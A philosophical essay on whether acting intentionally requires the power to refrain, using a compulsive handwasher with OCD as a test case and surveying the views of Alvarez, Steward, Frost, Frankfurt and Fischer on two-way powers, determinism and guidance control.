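# The Power to Refrain, Intentional Action and Compulsive Behaviour

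## The claim and the terms it depends on

Philosophers of action ask what it is for a person to do something, as opposed to having something happen to her. One of their disputes is about the power to refrain. An invented but ordinary case shows the difficulty. Ruth has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). At work she touches a door handle, goes to the sink and washes her hands repeatedly for a quarter of an hour. She knows this is far more washing than any door handle calls for. When a colleague asks why she doesn't just stop, she says she can't.

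Ruth seems to be acting, and acting on purpose, when she turns the tap, reaches for the soap and works it between her fingers. If she really cannot stop, it seems that a person can act intentionally without the power to refrain. Some philosophers think that is impossible, because they take the power to refrain to be part of what acting is. Others think a person can act for her own reasons, and guide what she does, even if she was never able to refrain. The two camps disagree about what action is, but they can agree that nobody should blame Ruth for being late back to her desk.

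### The refraining requirement

The disputed claim, the refraining requirement, is that a person does something intentionally only if she had the power to refrain from doing it. So if Ruth intentionally washes her hands at noon, she had the power at noon to refrain from washing them at noon. This makes the power to refrain necessary for intentional action but not sufficient. Ruth can hold her breath for a while, for example, but she mostly breathes without intending to.

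Maria Alvarez, in *Agency and Two-way Powers* (2013), traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that where acting is in our power, so is not acting. Capes's *Unavoidable Actions*, which defends the opposing view, quotes an earlier paper in which Alvarez wrote that for something to be a person's action "he should be capable of refraining from doing what he does". Capes also quotes Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who writes on mental disorder, as saying that "action involves the possibility of doing otherwise". Defenders often say that agency is a two-way power, meaning a single power to do something or refrain, where it is up to the agent which happens. Opponents can reply that an agent needs only what John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call guidance control, which lies in how she actually produces the action. On this view, she does not need regulative control, which includes a power to do otherwise.

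Alvarez and Pickard both speak of action in general, which may include more than intentional action. The *Introduction* (2026) to a journal issue on two-way powers records disagreement over whether such powers mark out free agency, rational agency or something broader. The refraining requirement is more modest than their claim, because it covers only intentional action. If every action needs a power to refrain, then every intentional action does, so one clear case of an intentional action without that power would refute both claims. A knee jerk under a doctor's hammer is not a counterexample to either, unless somebody can show that it is an action.

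### Responsibility and free will

The refraining requirement is related to the better-known principle of alternate possibilities, which Harry Frankfurt named in 1969 in order to argue against it. According to that principle, nobody is morally responsible for an action unless she was able to do otherwise. It sets a condition on moral responsibility, while the refraining requirement sets one on acting intentionally. Someone could accept the principle and reject the requirement. Such a person would say that Ruth washes her hands intentionally but, because she could not have refrained, is not responsible for it.

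The two claims connect more tightly in the other direction. Suppose that people are responsible only for what they do intentionally. (That is a strong assumption, since we blame drivers for accidents they never intended.) Then anyone who is responsible acted intentionally and, by the refraining requirement, could have refrained, which is one way of doing otherwise. Steward (2022), in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, uses a connection of this kind to defend the principle. She argues that the agent in Frankfurt's supposed counterexample exercises a two-way power when he acts, and that exercising such a power implies that he could have done otherwise. A verdict about action can therefore have consequences for responsibility, but it has to rest on considerations about action, or the argument will be circular.

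Alvarez regards the exercise of a two-way power as necessary for free agency but not sufficient. On her account, a man who signs a document because someone threatens him chooses to sign and could have refused, but he acts under constraint and most likely deserves no blame. So even if the refraining requirement is correct, it does not follow that people act freely whenever they act.

### Intentional action, and agency more widely

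Most discussion of intentional action starts from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On their early view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and a reason typically combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. Ruth wants to be rid of the contamination she feels on her skin, and she believes washing will remove it. Her reason has to make sense of the action from her point of view, but it need not be a good reason, and she need not think it is. Many philosophers now make only the weaker claim that people typically have reasons for what they do intentionally.

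An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In the encyclopedia's example, someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. If she doesn't know he is there, she turns on the light intentionally but does not intentionally alert him. Anscombe and Davidson treat this as one event with two descriptions, and count it as an action because it is intentional under at least one of them. (Alvin Goldman preferred to say that one action generates another, but the difference doesn't matter for refraining.) A rough test is whether the agent would accept the description as an account of what she was trying to do. Ruth would accept "washing my hands" but not "cracking the skin on my knuckles", though she may be doing that as well.

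The refraining requirement applies under the description that makes the action intentional. Alvarez imagines a person who presses a button without knowing that doing so will start a war. Because he doesn't know this, he has no power, in her sense, to start a war or refrain from starting one. He does have the power to press the button or not to, and starting the war counts as an exercise of his agency because he does it by pressing the button.

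Descriptions can also be coarse or fine, which affects how strong the requirement is. In a passage from an earlier book, which Capes discusses, Steward grants that a compulsive handwasher may reach a point where she has to wash. She can normally still choose hot water or cold, soap or no soap, a minute or a bit longer. Steward's condition on action is that some such details remain up to the agent. That condition is weaker than the refraining requirement as stated above, which in Ruth's case concerns the washing itself. If Ruth could choose the soap but not whether to wash, she would meet Steward's condition but not the refraining requirement for "washing her hands".

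Agency may be wider than intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people sometimes start an action spontaneously, for no reason and without any prior intention, and another on which simple organisms have a minimal kind of agency without beliefs or desires. Alvarez also includes preventing, allowing, doing sums in one's head and some cases of doing nothing. But the verb "do" also covers things that are not actions, such as fainting, digesting lunch and turning sugar into fat.

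### Refraining and merely not doing

At any moment there are countless things Ruth is not doing, but she refrains from very few of them. If she has never learned Dutch, she does not refrain from speaking Dutch. To refrain from doing something is to exercise agency in not doing it when doing it was an option.

In Alvarez's example of refraining, you see an acquaintance and decide not to greet him, to let him know that you disapprove of him. Your silence is an exercise of your agency, even if he never notices it. No separate mental act has to come first, because the decision may consist in your not greeting him there and then. By contrast, if someone forgets to feed the hamster and it dies as a result, she has not chosen to leave it hungry. Alvarez finds it unclear whether this kind of forgetting is an exercise of agency at all, but it is clearly not refraining.

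If the water supply fails, or Ruth slips on the way to the sink and knocks herself out, she will not wash her hands, but she will not have refrained from washing them either. So a defender of the requirement must show that Ruth could have left her hands unwashed as something she did, with the sink in reach, and not just that the washing might have failed to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a related contrast, which it takes from Alfred Mele. Anyone who throws a six with a fair die was able to throw a six in a thin sense of "able", though she had no control over the result. A thicker sense requires control, and the power to refrain is an ability in this thicker sense.

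### What "she could have refrained" can mean

"Could" covers more than one kind of ability. A person has a general ability to do something if she has the knowledge and skill for it, even when she is in no position to use them. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet can still serve in this sense. At the service line with a racquet and a ball, she can serve in a stronger sense, because nothing prevents her from serving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a specific ability. Capes calls it an in-the-moment ability, which means being in a position to do the thing on this occasion, given one's circumstances and state of mind.

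An opportunity is different from both. Alvarez follows Anthony Kenny in treating an ability as internal to the agent and an opportunity as external. Kenny admitted that the boundary is hard to draw precisely, and did not think it simply follows the edge of the body. Illness, like prison, can stop a person from using an ability she still has.

Two of Capes's cases distinguish general ability, opportunity and in-the-moment ability. In one, a pianist is trapped in an empty room. She still knows how to play, so she has the general ability, but without a piano she has no opportunity and therefore no in-the-moment ability. In the other, a concert pianist is asleep. If her piano is beside the bed, she has the general ability and nothing outside her prevents her from playing, but she cannot play while asleep. In-the-moment ability therefore depends on the agent's own condition as well as on her skill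 and surroundings.

| The pianist is | General ability to play | Opportunity to play | In-the-moment ability to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked in an empty room | yes | no | no |
| asleep beside her piano | yes | yes | no |
| awake at the keyboard | yes | yes | yes |

The same pattern holds for refraining. Suppose a much stronger person holds Ruth's hands under the tap. Ruth knows how to leave her hands unwashed, and does so for most of the day, but at this moment she has no opportunity to. She could have refrained only in the sense in which the locked-up pianist could have played. The case is not a counterexample to the refraining requirement, because the other person is washing Ruth's hands and Ruth is not.

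Now suppose that nobody is touching her and she is free to walk out the open door, but her dread of contamination is so strong that she cannot bring herself to leave the sink just then. She has the general ability to refrain, and she has the opportunity. If her account of herself is right, she lacks the in-the-moment ability, as the sleeping pianist does, though she is awake and active. In the rest of this report, an action is unavoidable when its agent lacked the in-the-moment ability to avoid it.

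The strength of the refraining requirement depends on which ability it requires. Capes, who believes that unavoidable actions are possible, points out that they are compatible with the requirement if it demands only a general ability to refrain. But the requirement is then much less interesting. Almost anyone who can wash her hands also has the general ability not to, so meeting the requirement would show almost nothing about Ruth's control over what she is doing at the sink. If the requirement is for in-the-moment ability instead, it is a substantial claim, and Ruth may be a counterexample to it. Alvarez requires both ability and opportunity, and adds that it must be up to the agent whether she uses them. Much of her disagreement with Capes is about whether this addition amounts to requiring in-the-moment ability.

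General abilities also vary in the range of circumstances in which a person can exercise them. Simon Kittle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, distinguishes abilities with a wide range from those with a narrow one. If Ruth could leave her hands unwashed in a friend's kitchen but never at the office, she would have a general ability to refrain, but a rather narrow one. Her ability to refrain in the kitchen would not show that she could refrain at the office.

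Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, then given the past and the laws, Ruth's washing was the only thing that could have happened at noon. Someone who counts the whole past and the laws as part of "her circumstances" will conclude that, under determinism, nobody ever has an in-the-moment ability to do anything except what she does. Combined with the refraining requirement, this would mean nobody ever acts intentionally. Philosophers disagree about whether ability should be understood so strictly. The worry applies equally to Ruth and to the colleague who rinses his hands once and goes back to work, whereas the puzzle about compulsion starts from an apparent difference between them and would remain if determinism were false.

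### Obsessions and compulsions

Clinicians diagnose OCD when a person has obsessions, compulsions or both, according to the MSD Manual's *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)*, which follows the current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR. *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* (Bergamin, Luigjes and colleagues, 2022) summarises the descriptions in DSM-5. Obsessions are recurrent thoughts, urges or images that the person experiences as intrusive and unwanted, and that in most people cause marked anxiety or distress. The person tries to ignore or suppress them, or to neutralise them with another thought or act. Compulsions are repetitive behaviours, such as washing, ordering and checking, or mental acts, such as counting and praying. An obsession prompts them, they follow rigid rules, and the person feels driven to carry them out. They are meant to reduce distress or prevent something dreadful,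 but they are either not realistically connected with that aim or clearly excessive. The World Health Organization's definition, which BMJ Best Practice reproduces, is very similar.

In these terms, Ruth's obsession is the recurring thought that the door handle has contaminated her, and her compulsion is the washing. Her insight is also typical. Bergamin and colleagues write that most patients recognise that their fears are excessive or irrational but keep performing the compulsions anyway. *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, a paper that treats OCD as the prototype of compulsive behaviour, gives the example of people who wash until they injure their skin, despite a conscious desire to do otherwise. It states that attempts to resist bring rising and eventually intractable anxiety.

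Such cases appeal to philosophers because a compulsive act looks quite unlike a twitch or a sneeze, yet the person performing it says, often with great conviction, that she cannot do otherwise. The act has a purpose and can take a quarter of an hour of attentive work. Pickard (2013), in *Psychopathology and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, observes that philosophers who want an example of someone who lacks the ability to do otherwise turn to psychopathology, citing addicts, kleptomaniacs, agoraphobics and obsessives. They suppose that these people have irresistible desires, which a person is unable, and not merely unwilling, to resist acting on. If Ruth's desire to wash is irresistible in that sense, and if she washes intentionally, then the refraining requirement is false on any reading that requires an in-the-moment ability.

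A defender of the requirement can challenge either condition. She can deny that compulsive washing is intentional action, however purposeful it looks, or she can deny, as Pickard does, that Ruth is unable to refrain. The diagnostic criteria do not settle which reply is right. They require that the patient "feels driven" to act, and a person can feel driven to do something that she is still able, with great difficulty, not to do.

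## Action as the exercise of a two-way power

The refraining requirement usually rests on a theory about powers. A power, in this sense, is something a thing can do. Fire can heat, water can dissolve salt, and a doctor can heal. According to the theory, acting is always the exercise of a two-way power, so anyone who acts had the power not to.

### Aristotle on fire and medicine

Aristotle drew the original contrast in his *Metaphysics*. Fire can heat but cannot cool, whereas a doctor can use medical skill to heal or harm a patient. The *Introduction* to the 2026 journal issue explains that Aristotle traced the difference to knowledge. Medical skill involves an account of what health is, and someone who grasps that account also knows what it is to lack health. Aristotle called powers of this kind rational.

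Aristotle argued that a rational power such as medicine, which can produce both health and sickness, needs desire or choice to decide between these effects. When fire is close to wax and nothing gets in the way, it has to heat the wax. If medicine worked like that, a doctor with a patient in front of her and nothing to stop her would have to make the patient well and ill at once, which is impossible.

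But healing and harming are both things a doctor does, whereas the refraining requirement calls for a power to act or not to act. Alvarez relies here on Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that where acting is in our power, so is not acting. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, appeals instead to a passage in the *Metaphysics* about powers that need not operate even when conditions are right. She takes the passage to cover animals as well as people.

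Two papers in the 2026 issue deny that Aristotle held any such view. Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, points out that the Greek phrase translated as "in our power" is unrelated to Aristotle's word for a power, and prefers the translation "up to us". In context, Aristotle is arguing that vice is up to us just as virtue is. His argument requires only that people, rather than nature, necessity or chance, are the cause of both what they do and what they leave undone, not that they exercise a single power in both cases.

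Campbell also rejects Steward's reading of the *Metaphysics* passage. The English translation Steward uses has "the animal" doing whichever of two things it desires, but the Greek has no word for "animal" there, and the preceding lines show that Aristotle is still contrasting rational powers with non-rational ones. Campbell even denies that healing and harming are exercises of medicine. On this reading, a doctor exercises her skill in contemplating what health or disease is, and she also needs a desire before she brings about either in a patient. Frost, writing in the same issue, similarly concludes that Aristotle's two-way powers consist in systematic knowledge, that voluntary action is a different topic, and that the powers have little to do with freedom.

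If Campbell and Frost are right, defenders of the refraining requirement lose a famous predecessor, but their claim could still be true. They also have a closer predecessor in the medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus. The *Introduction* describes how Stoic and then Christian writers in late antiquity came to think of the will as a power to make choices. For Scotus, the will could perform an act, perform its opposite or not act at all. Suppose Peter concludes, out of fear, that denying Christ is the best thing to do, all things considered. Scotus held that Peter could still choose not to deny him, while Scotus's intellectualist opponents held that Peter's choice had to follow his judgement. Modern defenders of two-way powers ask much the same question, whether a person's motives can fix what she does and still leave her able to refrain.

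### Alvarez on ability, opportunity and choice

Alvarez begins from the everyday idea that an agent is something that makes things happen. Acids and falling trees are agents in this sense too, so she needs to say how people differ. Her answer in *Agency and Two-way Powers* is that human agency always involves a two-way power. Let φ stand for any action, such as cooking an omelette. A person has a two-way power to φ at a time t if she has the ability and opportunity to φ at t, she has the ability and opportunity not to φ at t, and it is up to her which she does.

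The ability is general, a matter of know-how, and repeated success is a rough test for it. Someone with both the ability and the opportunity will normally succeed if she tries, but not always, just as a good golfer occasionally misses an easy putt.

To explain "up to her", Alvarez compares cooking with hearing. A person with working ears and nothing in the way will hear a loud noise. She can block her ears, but that changes the conditions. While the conditions hold, whether she hears isn't up to her, so hearing is a one-way power even though it belongs to a person. But when she has the eggs and the pan in front of her, it is still up to her whether she cooks. She settles that by choosing, which need not be a separate event in her mind. A diner, for example, may choose a main course simply by ordering it.

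Alvarez argues that a two-way power to cook or not cook can't be a pair of one-way powers, one for cooking and one for not cooking. A one-way power must operate whenever its conditions hold. So if a person had the ability and opportunity to φ, and also the ability and opportunity not to φ, and these were two one-way powers, she would both φ and not φ at the same time. The argument applies Aristotle's point about the doctor to acting and not acting.

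The appeal to contradiction works only if the two powers operate under the same conditions. An opponent can reply that the conditions include what the person wants, so that one power operates when she most wants to cook and the other when she doesn't. She is never in both states at once, so there is no contradiction. Steward, who uses a similar argument, acknowledges that her opponents can give this reply. Alvarez objects that if what a person can do depends on conditions outside her control, her power is really one-way, and it is no longer true that whenever she can act she can also not act. Alvarez may be right, but the appeal to contradiction still cannot persuade anyone who already thinks of wants as triggers.

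Alvarez's theory also covers whatever an agent does by exercising a two-way power, so it allows for unintentional actions, such as unknowingly starting a war by pressing a button. Alvarez says that in a qualified sense it was up to this person to start the war, since it was up to him to press the button. Had he known that pressing it would start a war, he would have had the relevant know-how, and starting the war could itself have been the exercise of a two-way power. People typically know what they are doing when they act intentionally, so this allowance does little to loosen the requirement on intentional action.

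By contrast, Alvarez attributes a reflex, such as the kick when a doctor taps someone's knee, to a system within the person and not to the person herself. Blinking, ducking and cowering fall on a continuum. The more someone can become aware of such a movement and suppress it, the closer it comes to being her own. Sleepwalkers can do complicated and purposive things, but because they aren't aware of what they are doing, Alvarez attributes their behaviour mostly to systems below the level of the person.

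A critic might suspect that this protects the theory from counterexamples by attributing whatever a person cannot help to some part of her. The emphasis on awareness partly answers that suspicion, since we can often tell whether someone is aware of what she is doing without first deciding whether she could have refrained. It also limits what Alvarez can say about compulsions. Ruth is awake at the sink and knows what she is doing, so Alvarez cannot treat her as a sleepwalker. Alvarez in fact holds that people with OCD keep the ability to refrain.

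### Whether determinism leaves room for two-way powers

Compatibilists about two-way powers think that people could have them even if determinism were true. Incompatibilists deny this, and Alvarez takes neither side. She considers the objection that determinism would rule out two-way powers, so that anyone who accepts her theory must give up either determinism or human agency. One possible reply is that we know people act, so determinism must be false. Another is that the objection confuses two kinds of possibility. There might be only one physically possible future even though what the agent did was still up to her in the sense that matters for action. Alvarez needs only one of these replies to work, and concludes that the objection is at the very least inconclusive.

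Helen Steward, an incompatibilist, argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that to act is to settle something, which means making events go one way at a moment when they could have gone another. Someone who stands up now settles whether she will be sitting a second later, even if she has not thought about it. People do many things from habit or without any reason, and Steward (2014), in *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, says she wanted to account for these too, along with the wanderings of animals. She finds it incredible that the state of the early universe and the laws of nature could have fixed every detail of an animal's path.

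Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, sets out her main argument, which in outline runs like this:

1. Whenever an agent acts, she settles some matter at that time, such as whether her arm goes up.
2. Nobody can settle a matter at a time if it was already settled before then.
3. If determinism is true, everything that happens was already settled long before.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody ever acts.

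When a brick breaks a window or a building falls on a passer-by, we trace the event back to whatever set it off, such as the person who threw the brick or an earthquake. By contrast, Steward thinks earlier causes influence what an agent does but don't necessitate it, and that the agent herself turns the influence into activity. If earlier causes did necessitate her action, they would be its real source and she would only be passing on their effects. Steward thinks a person can be the source of an action only if she has alternatives to it, though some philosophers separate being the source from having alternatives.

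Clarke objects that "settle" has more than one meaning. Suppose he reads about the Kennedy assassination, talks to people who know the subject and finally makes up his mind whether Oswald acted alone. In one sense he settles what he believes at that moment, since his mind was not made up before. Yet if determinism is true, his belief was already settled in another sense, because earlier conditions were always sufficient for his reaching it at that moment. These two kinds of settling are compatible. Clarke is willing to grant that agents settle things when they act, but the argument fails at its second step unless the ordinary concept of agency involves the kind of settling that determinism rules out.

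In the book, Steward had already allowed for a weaker sense of "settle", in which a person can settle something that earlier events had determined. In her *Reply to Sean Clancy*, another critic, she explains that she conceded only that one could reasonably use the word that way. According to Clarke, she told him at a meeting in 2014 that a later part of the book answered his objection, but he could not identify the argument she had in mind. She also published *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee* that year. The comparison with bricks and buildings gives some reason to prefer the stronger sense, but it seems to persuade only those who already think that an agent must be an ultimate source, with nothing further back that guarantees what she does. A compatibilist can say that a decision is a good enough source even if it has a complete causal history.

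Steward thinks that agents control their own parts, and worries that they couldn't if each state of the brain's cells necessitated the next, because the agent would have nothing left to cause. In *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, Beebee (2014) replies that sufficient causes at a lower level need not exclude causes at a higher one. Steward insists that a car can demolish a wall, even though the speed and mass of the impact also explain why the wall fell, and Beebee sees no reason why Steward can't treat agents the same way. Steward also allows that a whirlpool can affect the water molecules that make it up. A whirlpool with no animals nearby to disturb it could presumably be deterministic, so this kind of influence doesn't seem to require indeterminism.

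Steward could answer that agents settle things and whirlpools don't. But then her argument would rest on the idea of settling, and control over one's parts would provide no separate reason to think that action requires indeterminism. Beebee ends more sympathetically. Someone who is sure that laws of nature cover everything that happens will see Steward's view as a threat to the existence of agency and demand a very strong argument for it, while someone who regards that belief about laws as an article of faith has much less to lose by accepting the view and can do so on weaker grounds.

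In *Responses*, Steward (2013) concedes that compatibilism can take far more sophisticated forms than the one she mainly attacked in the book. The dispute remains open, but since determinism would affect Ruth and her colleague alike, we can reach a verdict on compulsion without settling it.

### Frost's dilemma

A more basic objection is that the idea of a two-way power may not make sense. Kim Frost posed it as a dilemma in 2019, and Steward quotes and answers it. Frost assumes, as most philosophers of the subject do, that a power is defined at least partly by what it is a power to do. Either a single description covers both ways of exercising the supposed power to sing or refrain from singing, or none does. If one does, the power seems to be one-way, just as the power to cry on any day of the week is not a seven-way power. If none does, there seem to be two powers, one to sing and one to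 refrain, and nothing special about having both.

Frost's own solution returns to Aristotle. A doctor who knows the steps that lead to health thereby knows the steps that lead away from it, so one body of knowledge explains both healing and harming. Steward doubts that this will work for rational powers generally. A person can use her French for good or bad purposes, but it is hard to say what would be the opposite of French in the way that disease is the opposite of health. Steward also wants two-way powers to extend to animals that have no such knowledge.

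Steward answers the dilemma by taking the "two ways" to be two ways things might go when someone has the power and a chance to use it, rather than two ways of using it. If a person who can sing doesn't, she hasn't exercised her power to sing at all. Steward made the same point in 2013, when she remarked that she had not sung for the past hour and had not spent the hour exercising the negative half of a power. On her view, singing is an action because the singer was able not to sing, even though not singing needn't involve doing anything.

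This avoids Frost's dilemma, since only one kind of exercise needs describing, but it invites another objection. A radium atom may or may not emit a particle at a given moment, and if the emission is truly random, nothing beforehand necessitates either outcome. The atom therefore seems to have a two-way power on Steward's definition. Steward accepted this conclusion in her 2012 book but withdrew it in 2020. She now says that radium has a general power to emit particles, but not a power at noon to emit one at noon. No circumstance could trigger an emission at that moment, and nothing about the atom at that moment explains why one happened. By contrast, if someone drops salt into water at noon, the water has the power at noon to start dissolving it.

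The revision seems right about radium, but it also shows how much of the theory depends on the phrase "up to the agent". Because its decay is random, a radium atom has two possible futures, but it has no control over which comes about. An agent is supposed to have that control as well as the two possible futures, and the phrase "up to her" names this combination without explaining it.

### Whether desire is one more condition

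Frost had earlier suggested that compatibilists could borrow Aristotle's idea that desire determines how someone uses a two-way power. A doctor's skill and the presence of a patient don't determine whether she will heal, but they do once her desire is added. The difficulty is to explain why desire isn't just another condition, as being close to a fire is a condition for wax to melt. If desire is just another condition, the doctor has to heal once all the conditions are in place, and her power is one-way.

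Steward argues the point further with the example of a doctor who suffers from periodic attacks of anxiety so severe that he lacks the confidence to work. He keeps his medical knowledge throughout, and when the anxiety passes he can practise again. If freedom from anxiety is a condition for using his skill, then some psychological states count as conditions, and a compatibilist has to say why desire doesn't. If it isn't, she has to explain how the anxiety differs from a temporary paralysis, which would stop him just as effectively. The example matters for OCD because Ruth's dread might give her a powerful motive for washing, or it might, like paralysis, temporarily deprive her of the power to do anything else.

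Steward suggests that desire, in the relevant sense, need not exist before the action. We see what somebody has done and conclude that she wanted to do it, unless there is a special reason to think otherwise. Steward mentions compulsion as one such reason. This exception is important because Ruth feels the urge to wash before she reaches the sink, and nobody has to infer it afterwards. So even if Steward is right about ordinary wanting, we still need an account of urges that come before an action and push a person to act.

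### Whether the power is a power to cause

Alvarez and Steward both describe acting as causing something to happen. Raising an arm, for instance, is causing the arm to rise. The *Introduction* reports an argument by Thomas Pink that incompatibilists cannot say this. Pink thinks that a free agent determines what happens, but that nothing makes it inevitable that she will do so. He calls this contingent determination. He argues that a cause either determines its effect non-contingently or leaves it undetermined. Neither fits a free agent, so he concludes that her two-way power isn't a power to cause things.

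Vanessa Carr argues in a 2026 paper, also summarised in the *Introduction*, that nothing can determine an outcome contingently, whether by causing it or in some other way. To determine an outcome is to guarantee it, and so not to leave it open. This seems to be a problem for incompatibilists, who want agents to determine what they do without determinism. Carr's solution is that the action itself determines the result. If Ruth raises her arm, then necessarily her arm rises. The rising is identical with the raising, or a part of it, or what it consists in, rather than a separate event that the raising brings about. The determination is therefore not causal. It doesn't imply determinism either, because nothing before the action guaranteed that the arm would rise.

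Carr's proposal removes an apparent inconsistency but explains little about the power to refrain. Ruth's raising her arm guarantees that the arm rises, whether or not she could have kept it still, so the proposal doesn't settle that question.

### What an intentional act has to satisfy

Alvarez's conditions are fairly demanding, because Ruth must meet all of them at the moment she washes. But refraining need not be easy or at all likely, and she needs no motive for it. Alvarez holds that motives help explain whether people use their abilities, but are not conditions for having them.

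Steward asks for less than this in one respect. Her *Précis* requires only that no individual action be a necessitated event. Someone with strong reasons for doing one thing may find it inconceivable to choose another. Given the laws and earlier conditions, it may even be impossible for her to get through a certain period without doing something of that type. But it must be possible for the particular action she performs not to occur. In 2020 Steward states the condition more strongly, saying that an agent can act differently on the same occasion, with all earlier conditions held fixed. Even so, acting differently might only mean doing the same sort of thing in another way.

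This fits what Steward says about the compulsive handwasher, who may have to wash but can still control some of the details. A person could therefore accept this part of Steward's theory of action but reject the requirement that an agent be able to refrain.

For Steward, not acting is merely leaving a power unused, whereas Alvarez describes refraining as an exercise of agency. So even if Ruth were able not to wash in Steward's sense, that alone would not show that she could refrain in Alvarez's.

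Alvarez's version, then, is the one that a clear case of unavoidable intentional action would refute. Ruth has the ability and the opportunity to refrain, as Alvarez understands them, so the condition in doubt is whether refraining is up to her. Alvarez explains this in terms of choice, so the question is whether Ruth can choose to leave the sink when her dread is strongest. The answer may change between the start and the end of the quarter of an hour she spends there.

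## Whether control over an action includes the power to stop it

There is a shorter route to the refraining requirement, which needs no theory of powers. It starts from the thought that people have control over what they do intentionally:

1. If a person does something intentionally, she has control over doing it.
2. If a person has control over doing something, she is able to refrain from doing it.
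3. So if a person does something intentionally, she is able to refrain from doing it.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who believes that Ruth washes her hands intentionally and cannot refrain has to give up one of the premises.

In *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'*, Alvarez (2009) argues that an agent must be able to refrain, because what a person does isn't his action unless he has some control over it. Pickard treats choice as central to the concept of action, and argues that addiction can impair a person's control over her behaviour without removing it entirely. Applied to addiction, Alvarez's argument leads to a dilemma. Getting hold of a drug can take flexible planning over a long period, which looks like action. Either it is action, in which case the addict must be able to refrain and her desire for the drug is not irresistible, or the desire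 is irresistible and the planning is not action.

### What supports the premises

Cases in which control is missing strongly support the premise that intentional action requires control. Alvarez imagines an earthquake that shakes Jim's limbs exactly as they move when he dances the samba. Jim isn't dancing, or even moving his limbs, because the earthquake is moving them. In an example that goes back to Davidson, a climber intends to let go of the rope that holds up his companion, and the thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His intention caused the rope to slip, but he didn't let go intentionally.

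In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) thinks such examples trouble us because the agent has lost control, which suggests that we think acting intentionally requires control. Di Nucci admits that a theory of action might not need a separate control condition, since it might explain control in terms of an action's causes. But the premise that acting intentionally requires control doesn't depend on how control is analysed.

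It is less obvious that control includes the ability to refrain. Alvarez defends this claim partly by pointing to reflexes such as blinking. She thinks we call these reactions rather than actions precisely because they result from urges people cannot resist. She also cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote that "power to produce any effect implies power not to produce it" and thought that without the latter there would be necessity instead of power.

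The comparison with reflexes doesn't tell us how to classify Ruth's washing. Someone who blinks at an approaching fly usually can't help it, but she also has no goal in mind, isn't following a plan and couldn't give her reason for blinking. Any of these might explain why the blink isn't an action. If Ruth can't stop washing, she shares that inability with the blinker, but she has a goal, follows a plan and can give her reason.

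Reid's remark is open to a different reply. In *Agency without Avoidability*, Shabo considers a man whose beliefs and desires deterministically lead him to squeeze a trigger. Shabo finds it much more natural to say that the man must squeeze the trigger than to deny that squeezing it is something he does. This is mainly an argument against incompatibilists such as Steward, and Alvarez can avoid it because she takes no side on determinism. But Shabo also thinks she gives no compelling reason to set the standard for unavoidable behaviour so high, and suggests that some symptoms of severe phobias and addictions may be actions the person cannot avoid.

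Alvarez's further argument is simpler and probably better. She writes that if a person could not have refrained from doing something, then whether he did it was not up to him or under his control. That seems right. But the examples of Jim and the climber show only that an agent needs control over what her body is doing as she acts, which neither man has. They don't show that she needs control over *whether* she acts. If "control" means one of these things in the first premise and the other in the second, the argument is invalid.

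### Steering without being able to go elsewhere

Fischer and Ravizza make the ambiguity explicit by distinguishing guidance control from regulative control. Fischer (2010) explains the distinction in *Precis of My Way* with two examples of driving a car. In one, a driver wants to turn right, signals, turns the wheel and carefully takes the car round the corner. He has guidance control because he actually guides the car, and he also has regulative control because he could have guided it to the left instead.

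In the other case the steering is faulty, though the driver doesn't know it. If he tried to steer anywhere but right, the car would still go right, along exactly the path it actually takes. He wants to go right, so the steering works normally. Fischer holds that the driver guides this car just as he guides the sound one, since he doesn't send it to the right by sneezing or having a seizure. Yet he couldn't have made it go left, so Fischer says that he controls the car but doesn't have control over its movements.

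Fischer compares this to an example from John Locke. A man in a room doesn't know that the door is locked. He considers leaving but decides to stay. Locke says that the man stays voluntarily, even though he couldn't have left.

These cases don't quite refute the premise that control includes the ability to refrain. The driver intentionally steered the car to the right, and he could have refrained from doing that, even though the car would have gone right anyway. If he had tried to turn left, it would have ended up in the same street, but he wouldn't have steered it there. Similarly, Locke's man could have got up and tried the door. Fischer concedes that both of them could have decided on something else and tried to do it.

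A real counterexample would have to remove those alternatives as well. Frankfurt's 1969 case, in which somebody stands ready to interfere with the agent's brain, tries to do this, and Fischer relies on similar cases. Steward (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and the Irrelevance of Physics*, replies that there is no action without the power to refrain, so we can't first establish that an agent acted and then ask separately whether she had alternatives. According to Shabo, Fischer answered that examples like Frankfurt's can be used against this claim about action as well as against the principle of alternate possibilities.

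### Responsiveness to reasons

Fischer's definition of guidance control has two parts, and both concern the "mechanism" that produces an action. He uses the word loosely to mean the way the action comes about, such as ordinary practical reasoning.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. We test this by keeping the kind of mechanism fixed, imagining that the agent has good reasons to do something else, and asking how she would respond. Receptivity is the ability to recognise the reasons there are, including some moral ones. Reactivity is the ability to choose in line with reasons that she recognises as sufficient. According to *Killing and letting die*, which applies Fischer's account to responsibility for deaths, the agent must show a recognisable pattern of receptivity but need only be minimally reactive. Someone might therefore meet this requirement even if she recognises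 many reasons to stop and would act on very few.

*The Myth of Zero-Sum Responsibility* contrasts a typical thief with a kleptomaniac. The thief would probably leave the goods alone if she were confident of being caught, or if the theft would kill every child in an orphanage. A kleptomaniac who steals no matter what does not respond to such considerations, and other things being equal we excuse her.

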